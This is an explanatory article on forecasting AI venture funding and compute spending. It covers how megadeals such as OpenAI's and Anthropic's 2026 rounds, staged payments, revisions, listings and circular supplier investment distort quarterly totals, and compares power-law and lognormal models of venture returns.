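# Forecasting AI investment when a few very large deals dominate the totals

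## What the AI investment totals count and how few deals they rest on

Figures for investment in artificial intelligence (AI) count either venture funding or compute spending. Venture funding is the money that private companies raise by selling new shares to investors. Compute spending is what companies pay for the machinery that trains and runs AI models. Most of it is capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Both totals run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and both depend on a small number of companies, which makes them hard to forecast. Car sales are easier to forecast because they result from millions of separate decisions, whose surprises mostly cancel out. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took more than a third of all the venture money raised in the world, and no surprise elsewhere was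 large enough to offset it.

A venture total is a sum of rounds. A round is one sale of new shares by a private company to investors, while "deal" is a looser word that also covers other single transactions. Private companies need not publish accounts, so data companies have to find the rounds, partly from press releases and regulatory filings. PitchBook, owned by the research firm Morningstar, keeps one of the main databases. It publishes a quarterly monitor of the US market with the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of American venture investors. KPMG, the accounting and advisory group, uses PitchBook's data for a quarterly global count. Crunchbase and CB Insights publish competing totals from their own databases.

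Compute spending is easier to total. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the operators of the biggest cloud and data-centre businesses (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, with Oracle in some counts). They are listed companies that report their capex every quarter, so an analyst can add up four or five figures from their accounts.

Venture totals depend partly on convention. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026) counts equity investment in US startups from any outside source, including individuals, corporations and institutions as well as venture funds. It includes financings that mix debt with shares but excludes debt-only financings and money raised on the stock market. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, more than any private round that quarter, and none of it is in the venture total. SpaceX had by then bought xAI, an AI developer that had raised $20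 billion privately earlier that year. A company can therefore drop out of the series while raising more than ever. At mid-year, when OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had both filed for listings, PitchBook-NVCA expected such departures to reduce the number of very large rounds for a while, though not necessarily to end them.

Venture funding and compute spending can't simply be added together, because the same dollar can appear in both. In *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, the PitchBook analyst Kyle Stanford (2025) describes a "somewhat circular economy" of chip makers, model developers and hyperscalers. Big technology companies supplied much of the capital in the largest rounds of 2025. A model developer that raises money from a cloud company may spend it on that company's computing services. The cloud company then buys chips to provide those services, and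 that purchase counts as capex.

Many people want forecasts of these totals. Venture funds and their investors plan their own fundraising around the market, chip and electricity suppliers must decide how much capacity to build, and legislators weighing taxes on AI and data centres need to estimate what there will be to tax. Researchers who forecast AI progress also use spending as a guide to how much computing power developers will have. A forecast in the PitchBook-NVCA monitor shows how very large deals make the totals hard to forecast. J.P. Morgan, which sponsors the publication, estimated that stock-market listings would raise $60 billion to $70 billion in 2026, "excluding any mega-listings". SpaceX's listing alone had already raised more than that.

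### The quarterly venture series

KPMG's worldwide count is the most convenient series to follow. The 2025 figures in the table below come from KPMG's *Global VC investment rises in Q3'25* (2025), except those for the fourth quarter, which come from the April 2026 release that also reported the record first quarter (KPMG, 2026). KPMG added the second quarter in July (KPMG, 2026) and has since put the third at $170.9 billion across 8,341 deals.

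| Quarter | Venture funding worldwide ($ billion) | Change on previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 | 112.0 | |
| Q3 2025 | 120.7 | +8% |
| Q4 2025 | 128.6 | +7% |
| Q1 2026 | 330.9 | +157% |
| Q2 2026 | 227.4 | −31% |
| Q3 2026 | 170.9 | −25% |

Extending a line through the three 2025 quarters would have given a forecast of about $137 billion for the next quarter. The longer record would not have helped much. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) gives quarterly totals back to 2020, with some past quarters revised (the second quarter of 2025 is now $127.5 billion). After the boom of 2021, the total fell to $83.2 billion in early 2024, and it was between $120 billion and $134 billion in each of the five quarters to the end of 2025. The old record was $210.8 billion, set in the fourth quarter of 2021, which KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) says people once considered a nearly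 unmatchable outlier. The first quarter of 2026 beat it by $120 billion. Without OpenAI's $122 billion round, that quarter would have fallen just short of the old record.

Other compilers report different totals. Crunchbase put worldwide venture funding in the third quarter at $159 billion, of which $102 billion, or 64%, went to AI companies, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). CB Insights put the same quarter at $187.2 billion, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a summary of its data in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The $28 billion gap is larger than any single round that quarter. Almost all of it is in non-AI funding, which was about $57 billion by Crunchbase's count and about $84 billion by CB Insights', while CB Insights' AI total was $103.3 billion, close to Crunchbase's. The gap between CB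 Insights and KPMG for the record first quarter was wider, with $286 billion in CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026), which counts only equity deals, and $330.9 billion from KPMG.

All three compilers reported that funding fell between the second and third quarters, KPMG and Crunchbase by about 25% and CB Insights by 15%. A forecasting question about "global venture funding" has no definite answer unless it names the compiler, and a series that combines figures from two compilers will contain jumps that never happened.

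### How few rounds make the difference

KPMG counted 8,464 venture deals worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, which raised $330.9 billion. Ten of them, each of $2 billion or more, brought in over $206 billion. The largest was OpenAI's, followed by those of Anthropic ($30.6 billion), xAI ($20 billion), the self-driving car company Waymo ($16 billion) and the data-software company Databricks ($7 billion). Together these five US companies raised $195.6 billion, 59% of the worldwide total. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) gives the same dollar figure in its first-quarter monitor.

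In the second quarter, the ten largest deals came to $105 billion, most of it from Anthropic's $65 billion round. The headline total fell by $103.5 billion from the first quarter, and about $101 billion of that fall came from the difference between each quarter's ten largest deals. The several thousand other companies raised nearly the same amount in both quarters, just under $125 billion in the first and about $122 billion in the second.

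US figures follow the same pattern over a longer period. Stanford calculated that the ten largest US deals made up 18.8% of deal value in 2015 and 38.9% in the first nine months of 2025. Four deals, the largest of them $40 billion, accounted for 31% in those nine months. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) found that half the money invested in 2025 as a whole went to 0.05% of completed deals, which works out to about eight rounds. OpenAI's round in early 2026 was larger than any earlier quarterly total for the US market, according to the PitchBook-NVCA data in GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records thanks to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's round in the same quarter was one-fourth the size of OpenAI's but still exceeded all US deals under $100 million combined.

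PitchBook calls a round of $100 million or more a megadeal. Deals below that line took 43.8% of US venture money in 2024, 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. In dollars, they raised about $94 billion in 2024, about $106 billion in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which is close to the 2025 pace. Their share fell because total venture funding grew to $412.7 billion in those six months. Stanford had argued that the four giant deals of 2025 were probably not diverting money from the rest of the market, since so much of it came from technology companies with their own reasons to spend. If that is right, a forecaster can treat the giant rounds as an addition to a fairly steady base and estimate the two separately. But the base has been steady for only two or three years, and 2021 and 2022 show that it can also change a lot.

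In the third quarter of 2026, Databricks and Safe Superintelligence, a young AI laboratory, raised the largest rounds by Crunchbase's count, at $5 billion each. CB Insights again differs, ranking a $10 billion raise by OpenAI first. Even that raise would be only about 5% of CB Insights' total for the quarter, whereas OpenAI's first-quarter round made up 37% of KPMG's total.

Crunchbase counted a record 27 companies that raised rounds of $1 billion or more in the third quarter, up from 16 in the second and 14 in the first. Together they raised roughly $53 billion, or about $2 billion each, which was around a third of all funding that quarter. Their combined total was less than half of what OpenAI had raised in a single round six months earlier. Smaller rounds supplied the other $106 billion or so. Over the three quarters, the number of billion-dollar rounds nearly doubled while total funding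 roughly halved. Because the count rose and the total fell in both the second and third quarters, a forecaster who assumed that the total would follow the count would have been wrong about its direction each time, even with a perfect forecast of the count.

Funding was nearly as concentrated in the wider group of megadeals. CB Insights recorded 299 megadeals among some 6,900 deals in the third quarter, and they brought in $149.2 billion, about 80% of the funding.

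### Mean, median and heavy tails

One very large round can pull the average far above what most companies raise. Suppose ten companies raise, in millions of dollars, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 460. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of rounds, is $50 million, but nine of the ten companies raised less than a quarter of that. The median, the value with half the rounds below it and half above, is $3.5 million. Without the largest round, the mean drops to $4.4 million and the median only to $3 million.

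The real figures are close to the invented ones. For the first nine months of 2026, Kommersant gives CB Insights' mean deal as $49.8 million and its median as $3.4 million. In 2025 the mean was $23 million and the median $3 million, so the mean more than doubled while the median grew by about an eighth. (The mean probably leaves out rounds of undisclosed size, because dividing the $698.3 billion total by about 23,500 deals gives only $30 million.) The median is the better guide to what a founder can expect to raise, but it doesn't help forecast the total, which equals the number of rounds times the mean. The mean depends on a few very large rounds that may or may not happen.

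A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are common enough to dominate sums and averages. Wealth and the sizes of venture rounds are distributed this way, but human height is not, since the tallest person in a stadium adds nothing noticeable to the crowd's combined height. Some heavy tails are heavier than others, and two mathematical forms come up repeatedly in work on venture capital.

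A power law is a heavy tail in which the chance of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to x to the power minus α. Above some minimum size m, the rule reads

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in round size cuts the number of rounds by the same factor, however large the rounds already are. With α at 1.3, the factor is about 20.

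In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The distribution is also skewed, and it can look much like a power law over a wide range of sizes. Its far tail is thinner, because each tenfold increase in round size divides the number of rounds by a larger factor than the one before.

The table below gives the chance that a megadeal exceeds a given larger size. The power law in the second column starts at $100 million and has a tail index of 1.3, chosen only for illustration. The lognormal in the third column has a median of $3.4 million and puts 4% of all rounds above $100 million, which roughly matches the CB Insights data.

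| Size of round | Power law, α = 1.3 | Lognormal | Power law, α = 2.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over $1 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 200 |
| Over $10 billion | 1 in 400 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Over $100 billion | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 8 million |

The power law with α = 1.3 and the lognormal are so close at $1 billion that it would take a lot of data to tell them apart. But if 299 megadeals close every quarter, the power law produces a $100 billion round about once in seven years, and the lognormal about once in 670. The choice of curve matters most at these large sizes, where there are hardly any observations to show which one fits better.

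The tail index α also determines whether an average is meaningful. For a power law with α above 1, the mean of the values over m is m × α / (α − 1), so with α = 1.3 the average megadeal would be $433 million. The mean grows without limit as α falls towards 1, and it is infinite when α is 1 or below. Since the supply of money is finite, an infinite mean in practice describes a sample whose average keeps climbing as the sample grows, because every so often a new round outweighs most of those before it. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the sample average settles very slowly.

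Investors use "power law" more loosely, to mean that a few companies bring in most of the returns. Stanford writes that the venture market follows a power law distribution and gives no exponent. The claim may well be true, but concentration alone does not establish it. A lognormal distribution can also be very concentrated, and the ten invented rounds above, where one company has 92% of the money, do not follow any statistical law.

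### Two exponents for the same tail

Published exponents need one conversion before anybody compares them. The tail index describes the share of observations beyond a given size. Many papers instead report the exponent of the density, the curve that shows how thickly observations lie around a given size. The density is the rate at which the share beyond x shrinks as x increases, so it comes from differentiating the rule above:

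p(x) = α × m^α / x^(α + 1)

The power of x has gone up by one, so the density exponent is always the tail index plus one. A reported density exponent of 2.3 therefore means a tail index of 1.3.

The last column of the table shows what happens when a forecaster mistakes the density exponent, 2.3, for the tail index. A $100 billion round becomes a thousand times rarer. The average megadeal shrinks from $433 million to $177 million, and the share of megadeal money going to the largest 1% of megadeals falls from about 35% to about 7%. Papers use α for either exponent, so the symbol doesn't show which one is reported. The formula does, if the paper prints it. Otherwise, most such papers mention the value at or below which the mean is infinite, which is 2 for the density exponent and 1 for the tail index.

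## How a large deal is recorded

Quarterly totals count each round as a single amount in a single quarter. But a very large round is a set of contracts, with payments that can stretch over most of a year, so the compiler has to choose one date and one amount for all of them. Across thousands of ordinary deals, the effects of these choices roughly cancel out. For OpenAI's $122 billion round, the choice of date determines whether the totals show worldwide venture funding falling by almost a third in the following quarter or rising slightly.

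### From announcement to payment

OpenAI announced the round on 27 February 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes two agreements. The first required Amazon to buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March. The second required it to buy another $35 billion only once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States, although Amazon could choose to buy sooner. The second agreement would lapse if Amazon had not bought the shares by the end of 2028.

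SoftBank's promise was firmer. Its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) set out three payments of $10 billion each, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October (Japan time), and a listing could bring the last two forward.

The round closed on 31 March at $122 billion. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026), the extra money came from some two dozen institutions and from wealthy clients of three banks, and Nvidia still owed two payments of $10 billion. The Information warned that the total consisted of "commitments, not necessarily cash". Subtracting Amazon's conditional $35 billion and the $40 billion that Nvidia and SoftBank owed on later dates leaves about $47 billion paid around closing, or 39% of the announced total. The valuation still includes the full $122 billion, rising from $730 billion before the round to $852 billion after it.

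The table splits the round by the quarter in which investors paid or were due to pay. It assumes that Nvidia's first $10 billion and the smaller investors' money arrived by 31 March.

| Quarter of 2026 | Paid or due ($ billion) | Investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 | 37.0 | Amazon 15, Nvidia 10, others 12 |
| Q2 | 23.7 | Amazon 13.7, SoftBank 10 |
| Q3 | 41.3 | Amazon 21.3, SoftBank 10, Nvidia 10 |
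| Q4 | 20.0 | SoftBank 10, Nvidia 10 |

SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) dates the company's first payment to 1 April, one day after the first quarter ended, so the payment appears in the second quarter.

KPMG recorded all $122 billion of OpenAI's round in the first quarter. Its methodology explicitly assigns all of a venture fund's committed capital to the year of the fund's final close, but it gives no such rule for company rounds that investors pay in stages. Dating only this round by payment takes $85 billion out of the first quarter and adds $23.7 billion to the second. KPMG's totals become about $246 billion and $251 billion, and the 31% fall disappears. Investors may have paid for other large rounds in stages too, so these aren't corrected totals. Either convention is defensible, because the agreement date is when investors decided to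 invest, while the payment dates are a better guide to what OpenAI could spend.

Amazon had paid all of the conditional $35 billion by the end of July, according to Drecksler (2026) in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, even though OpenAI had not listed and Amazon did not name any milestone that had released the money. 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a summary of Financial Times reporting on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, explained that OpenAI had met neither condition and that Amazon chose to pay early. The payment came after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon to supply OpenAI with cloud services. A forecast that left out the conditional money in February would have been $35 billion too low within five months. I would not generalize from this case, though, because there are few conditional investments of this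 size to compare it with.

### Money promised before the round

A round can also include money that investors committed before the round was announced. Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that it had raised $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. Fortune (2026) reported that hyperscalers had already committed roughly $15 billion of this, including $5 billion that Amazon had announced in April. New commitments therefore came to about $50 billion.

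KPMG recorded the full $65 billion in the second quarter. That is reasonable for a data series that tracks completed rounds, as long as nobody also counts the earlier promises. Someone who adds up announced AI investments could count $80 billion for the same shares.

Amazon's investments also don't match Anthropic's rounds exactly. Amazon bought $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred stock in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. That was twice the amount it had announced in April. By the end of July it had paid $18 billion of a possible $33 billion. The remaining $15 billion is larger than all but a handful of the year's rounds, and it was publicly known months before anyone would have to forecast it.

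### How the past changes

Compilers keep revising their totals for quarters that have already ended. The table shows KPMG's worldwide totals, in billions of dollars, from four successive editions. The October column comes from KPMG's *Global VC investment remains strong, driven by AI* (2025) and the January column from its *Venture Pulse Q4 2025* (2026).

| Quarter | October 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
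| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | | 135.2 | 95.7 | 129.4 |
| Q2 2025 | 112.0 | 113.2 | 165.0 | 127.5 |
| Q3 2025 | 120.7 | 125.6 | 121.0 | 120.1 |
| Q4 2025 | | 138.1 | 128.6 | 131.2 |
| All of 2025 | | 512.1 | 510.3 | 508.2 |
| Q1 2026 | | | 330.9 | 332.9 |

The annual total changed by less than 1%, but the quarterly totals changed much more, most of all in the first half of 2025. Between January and April, the first-quarter total fell by $39.5 billion and the second-quarter total rose by $51.8 billion. By July, most of that shift had reversed.

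KPMG gave no reason, but the most likely cause is OpenAI's previous round, of about $40 billion. SoftBank agreed to it in March 2025, paid $7.5 billion at a first closing in April and paid the last $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to TechInformed's *SoftBank closes $41B OpenAI investment as Stargate buildout expands*. The text of KPMG's January edition placed the round in the third quarter, so there is a case for recording it in any quarter of 2025. KPMG's separate series for companies worth $1 billion or more changed in the same way between the January and April editions. Its first-quarter total fell by $40.8 billion and its second-quarter total rose by $50.6 billion, which is consistent with PitchBook having moved that one deal.

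In January, KPMG counted $138.1 billion across 7,981 deals in the fourth quarter of 2025. In April, KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) revised this to $128.6 billion across 10,097 deals, which raised the count by 27% and lowered the value by 7%.

The count rose because of the reporting lag. Companies publicise a billion-dollar round within hours, but PitchBook may learn of a small one months later. The first count for the third quarter of 2025 was 7,579 deals, and by January it had reached 9,434, according to InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*. The 1,855 added deals brought only $4.9 billion in funding, about $2.6 million each.

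The value fell because the US figure fell. *US AI megadeals drive global VC to USD $331 billion* (Bacudo, 2026) gave the April figure for US funding in the fourth quarter as $72.6 billion, down from $91.15 billion in January. The figures for Europe and Asia both rose over the same three months. Most of the US drop would be explained if PitchBook had removed or redated Anthropic's $15 billion round, which KPMG had listed in January as the quarter's largest. KPMG didn't confirm this either.

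The lag creates false declines. In January the latest count, 7,981, appeared to be 15% below the third quarter's 9,434, and in April the new count of 8,464 appeared to be 16% below the fourth quarter's 10,097. Both comparisons set a quarter's first count against one that PitchBook had been updating for three more months. KPMG's first counts from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 were 7,579, 7,981, 8,464, 8,440 and 8,341, which is mild growth followed by a plateau. PitchBook estimates the missing deals by measuring how much earlier quarters grew between editions and scaling up the latest one, but those 27% and 24% revisions suggest that users shouldn't rely on the adjustment.

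KPMG revised its record total for the fourth quarter of 2021 from $212.0 billion in the January edition to $206.2 billion in the July edition, so a question about whether some quarter will "beat the 2021 record" needs to specify the dollar figure in advance.

### Why compilers disagree

For the first quarter of 2026, KPMG reported about $331 billion, Crunchbase about $300 billion and CB Insights $286 billion. If all three recorded the five largest US rounds at the same $195.6 billion, the rest of the market came to $135 billion for KPMG, $104 billion for Crunchbase and $90 billion for CB Insights. Crunchbase's total is 9% below KPMG's and CB Insights' is 14% below, but on that assumption KPMG's figure for the rest of the market is 50% larger than CB Insights'.

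Part of the difference comes from what counts as a venture round. PitchBook, which supplies KPMG's data, is more willing than CB Insights to count deals that include debt, but it generally excludes rounds in which a private equity firm is the only investor. KPMG's 2026 figures include $2 billion for DayOne, a Singapore developer of data centres, and $3 billion for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Another compiler could reasonably classify DayOne as infrastructure and ByteDance as a mature company.

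Totals also depend on the date a compiler stops adding deals. KPMG published its first-quarter figures on 15 April, and a compiler that stopped two weeks earlier would have missed some deals. The totals alone don't show how much each rule affects them.

Staged payments may also explain why CB Insights, unlike Crunchbase, ranked a $10 billion raise by OpenAI first in the third quarter. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) reports a $10 billion payment made on 1 July, and Nvidia owed the same amount that day. If CB Insights recorded one of these payments as a new deal after booking the whole round earlier in the year, it counted that $10 billion twice. It may equally have found a separate raise, so anyone using both series should check that entry before comparing them.

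### Companies that leave the series

PitchBook excludes any round by a company that has already gone public, been bought out or merged. It classifies going public as an exit, an event that lets existing investors turn their holdings into cash or tradable shares.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. None of that counts as venture funding under the rules that KPMG and PitchBook-NVCA use. The amount equals about four-fifths of all AI venture funding in the third quarter by Crunchbase's count, and nearly half of KPMG's $170.9 billion total for all industries. Anthropic accounted for $65 billion of the second quarter's total, but its IPO will add nothing to the fourth quarter's.

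Crunchbase and CB Insights appear to follow the same practice. The declines they reported for the third quarter imply second-quarter totals of about $212 billion and $220 billion, respectively. KPMG's total of $227.4 billion for the second quarter, when SpaceX went public, excludes the $75 billion the company raised. If either of the other two totals included that money, the remainder would be less than two-thirds of KPMG's total, a much wider gap than usual.

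The recorded size of a flotation depends on whether it includes the extra shares that banks have an option to sell. SpaceX's banks later used this option, which lifted the amount raised from $75 billion to $85.7 billion. Anthropic's $81 billion excludes any such shares, so the fair comparison is with SpaceX's $75 billion.

SpaceX bought xAI in the first quarter, so xAI left the venture market without an IPO. The $20 billion that xAI had raised from investors stays in the first-quarter venture total. Anything SpaceX has spent on xAI since then is internal and will not appear in any venture database. KPMG recorded the purchase as a $250 billion exit, which made up most of the quarter's $413.5 billion in exits. Adding that $250 billion to funding would be a serious error, because it was the price of a change of ownership.

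The exit series cannot fill the gap left by departing companies. It records a company that goes public at its value before the offering, regardless of how much it raised, so Anthropic will enter at more than $1 trillion. It also counts xAI twice, once on its own in the first quarter and again as part of SpaceX, which went public in June at a valuation above $2 trillion.

Money already promised can also drop out of the series. Under Amazon's agreement with OpenAI, Amazon would receive publicly traded shares if the conditions were met only after OpenAI listed, and PitchBook's rules would have excluded that purchase from the venture total. The same now applies to whatever remains of Amazon's promise to Anthropic, and a forecaster who expects OpenAI to list has to plan for a second gap in the series.

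### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Amazon and OpenAI signed a cloud contract on the same day that Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI. Amazon announced that OpenAI would use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The two deals are an example of the circular investment that Stanford described.

In an invented example of double counting, a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a laboratory. The laboratory spends the $10 billion on the cloud company's services, and the cloud company spends $6 billion on chips to provide them. Venture funding rises by $10 billion, the laboratory's computing bill by $10 billion and capex by $6 billion. Adding the three gives $26 billion of "AI investment", but the economy has acquired only $6 billion of chips and whatever else it took to run the service. The cloud company has its cash back, less its costs, and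 owns a stake in the laboratory.

How much of the real money returns to its source, and when, depends on contracts to buy computing capacity that run for years.

Suppliers promised about half the money in the two largest rounds of the year. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion, and hyperscalers had promised at least $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion. KPMG reports that corporate investors took part in rounds worth $274.6 billion in the first quarter, 82% of the total. That is an upper limit on what corporations invested, because KPMG counts the whole value of any round in which a corporation took part, however small its share.

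The link between venture funding and capex matters even when a forecaster doesn't add them together. If Amazon became less optimistic about AI, it might cut its capex and its investments in laboratories at the same time. Someone who forecasts the two separately and treats the errors as independent will be too confident about both.

Borrowing creates another overlap. SoftBank took out a bridge loan for the $10 billion it paid OpenAI in its first payment on the same day, and did so again for the second payment. A tally of AI-related debt and a tally of venture equity would each include that money.

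### Checklist for cleaning a series

1. Take every figure from one compiler, and write down the edition. Compare first counts with first counts, or take all the quarters from the latest edition.
2. List each billion-dollar round separately, with the dates of its announcement, signing, closing and payments, and the quarter to which the compiler booked it.
3. Split each of these rounds into money paid, money due on a fixed date and money that depends on a condition. Mark anything that investors had promised before the round.
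4. Add up the parts. In April, KPMG attributed $188.6 billion to five US companies, but that is the sum of the four largest rounds, and the fifth brings it to $195.6 billion.
5. Check press reports against the original. Bruno (2026), in *Venture capital globale booming in 1Q26, BeBeez, KPMG and CB Insights say*, gave KPMG's first-quarter count as 8,646 deals instead of 8,464.
6. Record the date on which a company floats or merges, and keep its later fundraising in a side series.
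7. Mark money from suppliers, and do not add venture funding to capex without removing the overlap.

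## Evidence for power laws in venture returns

Most of the evidence that venture capital follows a power law concerns investors' returns, though people often apply it to round sizes too. Studies usually measure returns as a multiple, the money an investor gets back divided by the money invested. An investment that doubles has a multiple of 2x, and one that fails completely has a multiple of zero. Researchers agree that a few investments produce most of the gains, but they disagree about the shape of the distribution's far tail, and so about whether the average return is finite.

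### How concentrated returns are

Correlation Ventures, a firm that uses data to choose which venture deals to join, compiled a sample of more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, reported that 65% of them returned less than investors had put in, while about 4% returned ten times the money or more. Many investors had used a rule of thumb that only a third of investments lose money. In the firm's later sample of more than 27,000 financings between 2009 and 2018, 64% lost money, according to Wccftech's *VCs Lose a Lot of Money Hunting for the 10x Return*. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, compared the two samples and found little difference, though some of the similarity comes from their overlap in 2009 to 2013.

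Correlation found a smaller share of losses when it counted dollars instead of deals. According to its own summary, which the site Slope of Hope reposted, 51% of the capital lost money. Larger investments must therefore have lost money less often than small ones.

Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, looked at more than 7,000 of its investments. About 6% returned at least 10x, and those produced 60% of its returns, according to *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020). That paper dates the investments from 1985 to 2014, while *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023) starts the same sample in 1975.

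Figures like these fit more than one curve. If all of Horsley Bridge's investments were the same size, a lognormal and a power law could both reproduce the 6% and the 60%. The lognormal has a median multiple of 0.6x and puts 61% of investments below 1x, close to what Correlation found. The power law has a tail index of about 1.2, but it has to start at 1x to match the figures, which would mean that no investment lost money. Advocates of the power law avoid this problem by applying it only to the winners.

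Correlation's figures allow a similar comparison. In the first sample, 35% of financings returned at least 1x and about 4% returned at least 10x. The table shows each curve extrapolated from these two figures.

| Multiple | Power law, α = 0.94 | Lognormal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1x or more | 35% | 35% |
| 10x or more | 4% | 4% |
| 100x or more | 1 in 220 | 1 in 1,090 |
| 1,000x or more | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 270,000 |
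| Average multiple | infinite | 2.2x |

Among 21,000 financings, the power law predicts about 96 returns above 100x and 11 above 1,000x. The lognormal predicts about 19 above 100x and most likely none above 1,000x. As with round sizes, we can tell which curve fits better only from the very largest outcomes.

### AngelList's estimates

Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, used data from AngelList, a platform for investing in startups where he led data science. He looked at investments that AngelList users had made before a company's Series C, typically its fourth round, and kept the 1,808 that were at least a year old and whose company had either exited or changed in value. He then fitted a power law to the investments that had made money. The density exponent was about 2.3, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1.3. Because the tail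 index is above 1, the average return is finite.

Othman also fitted a lognormal to the same data. It matched the observed returns closely up to about 10x, but its tail then declined much too fast. AngelList's best investment had returned more than 100x, which Othman judged virtually impossible under the lognormal, so he rejected that model.

That conclusion depends on few observations. Only 1% of the winning investments returned 22x or more, which is at most 18 of the 1,808 investments. Othman compared the curves on a chart but gave no formal test and no margin of error for the 2.3. He also compared random portfolios of ten investments with an equal stake in all 1,808. The equal stake beat 66% of the portfolios before fees, and 73% when he replaced the real gains with draws from the fitted power law. He took the similar results as support for the power law, but the gap could also mean that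 the fitted tail is a little heavier than the real one.

Six months earlier, Othman (2019) had made a bolder claim in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*. He modelled companies that grow fastest when young, so seed investors benefit from the early growth and the longest compounding. With growth rates from AngelList, the model gave winning seed investments a density exponent below 2, and therefore an infinite mean, once companies were a little over five years old. If that is right, making more investments raises the expected return on each dollar, and seed investors should back every credible deal. In *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), an interview published by Kauffman Fellows, Othman added that over ten years this strategy beat 90% to 95% of simulated investors who picked their deals.

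The argument depends heavily on which deals count as "credible". In the interview, Othman defined credible deals as "historical winning seed deals on AngelList" and conceded that this gives no guidance about future ones. He later narrowed the claim in *Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?* (2025), arguing that below some level of quality, winning startups no longer have an infinite-mean tail and investing in everything stops making sense. The finite mean he measured in 2020 doesn't strictly contradict the model, because the 1,808 investments included later rounds and companies only a year old.

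A simpler model in Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture* explains how growth can produce a power law at all. Suppose a company's value grows at a constant rate g. It reaches a multiple of x after ln(x)/g years. If companies exit at random, with the same chance every year and after t years on average, then the share still private after that long is

P(X > x) = e^(−ln(x) / (g × t)) = x^(−1 / (g × t))

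This is a power law with a tail index of 1/(g × t). With continuously compounded growth (g) of 26% a year and an average wait (t) of four years, the tail index is 0.96 and the density exponent is 1.96. Doubling the wait to eight years would halve the tail index, so companies that stay private for longer produce a heavier tail. Growth that slows with age, as Othman finds, makes the tail lighter.

Reaction Wheel also lists exponents for venture funds and angel investors, ranging from about 1.68 to 2.27. Many come from summary charts and have an error of 0.1 to 0.2 either way. Most of the exponents are within that margin of 2, so we can't tell from them whether the mean is infinite. The list isn't independent confirmation either, because one entry uses Correlation's data.

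Koh and Othman tested for an infinite mean in 10,665 real portfolios on AngelList. The average annual return rose by about 0.07 percentage points for each extra company in a portfolio. They counted this as evidence for a density exponent below 2, because under a finite mean the average multiple should not depend on portfolio size. They acknowledged that better investors might simply make more investments. Another problem is that they averaged annual rates of return, not multiples, and diversification can raise the average rate even without a heavy tail. Suppose one investment is worth nothing after four years and another is worth 4x. Held by separate investors, they return −100% and 41% a year, an average of −29%. Held together in equal amounts, they return 19% a year, although the average multiple is 2x in both cases.

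### The case for a lognormal

In *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital*, Cochrane (2004) tracked investments up to June 2000. Those that ended in a stock-market listing or an acquisition had an average return of 698%, with a standard deviation of 3,282%. He judged the distribution "well described by a lognormal".

Figures from the same paper allow a rough check of the lognormal. The log return, which is the natural logarithm of the multiple, had a mean of 108% and a standard deviation of 135% in that sample. A lognormal with those values implies an average return of about 630%, near the observed figure, but a standard deviation of about 1,670%, half the observed one. Because the standard deviation is very sensitive to the largest values, the biggest gains were probably larger than the lognormal predicts, although a few data errors could have the same effect. Othman's chart showed the same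 pattern, with a good fit for most investments and a shortfall at the top, so the two sets of results are more alike than their conclusions suggest.

Cochrane's main concern was selection bias. Outsiders learn what a private company is worth only when it lists, gets bought or raises money again, and all three are more likely after good news. In his illustration, every company lists as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every measured return would then be the same tenfold gain, no matter how the companies that never list perform.

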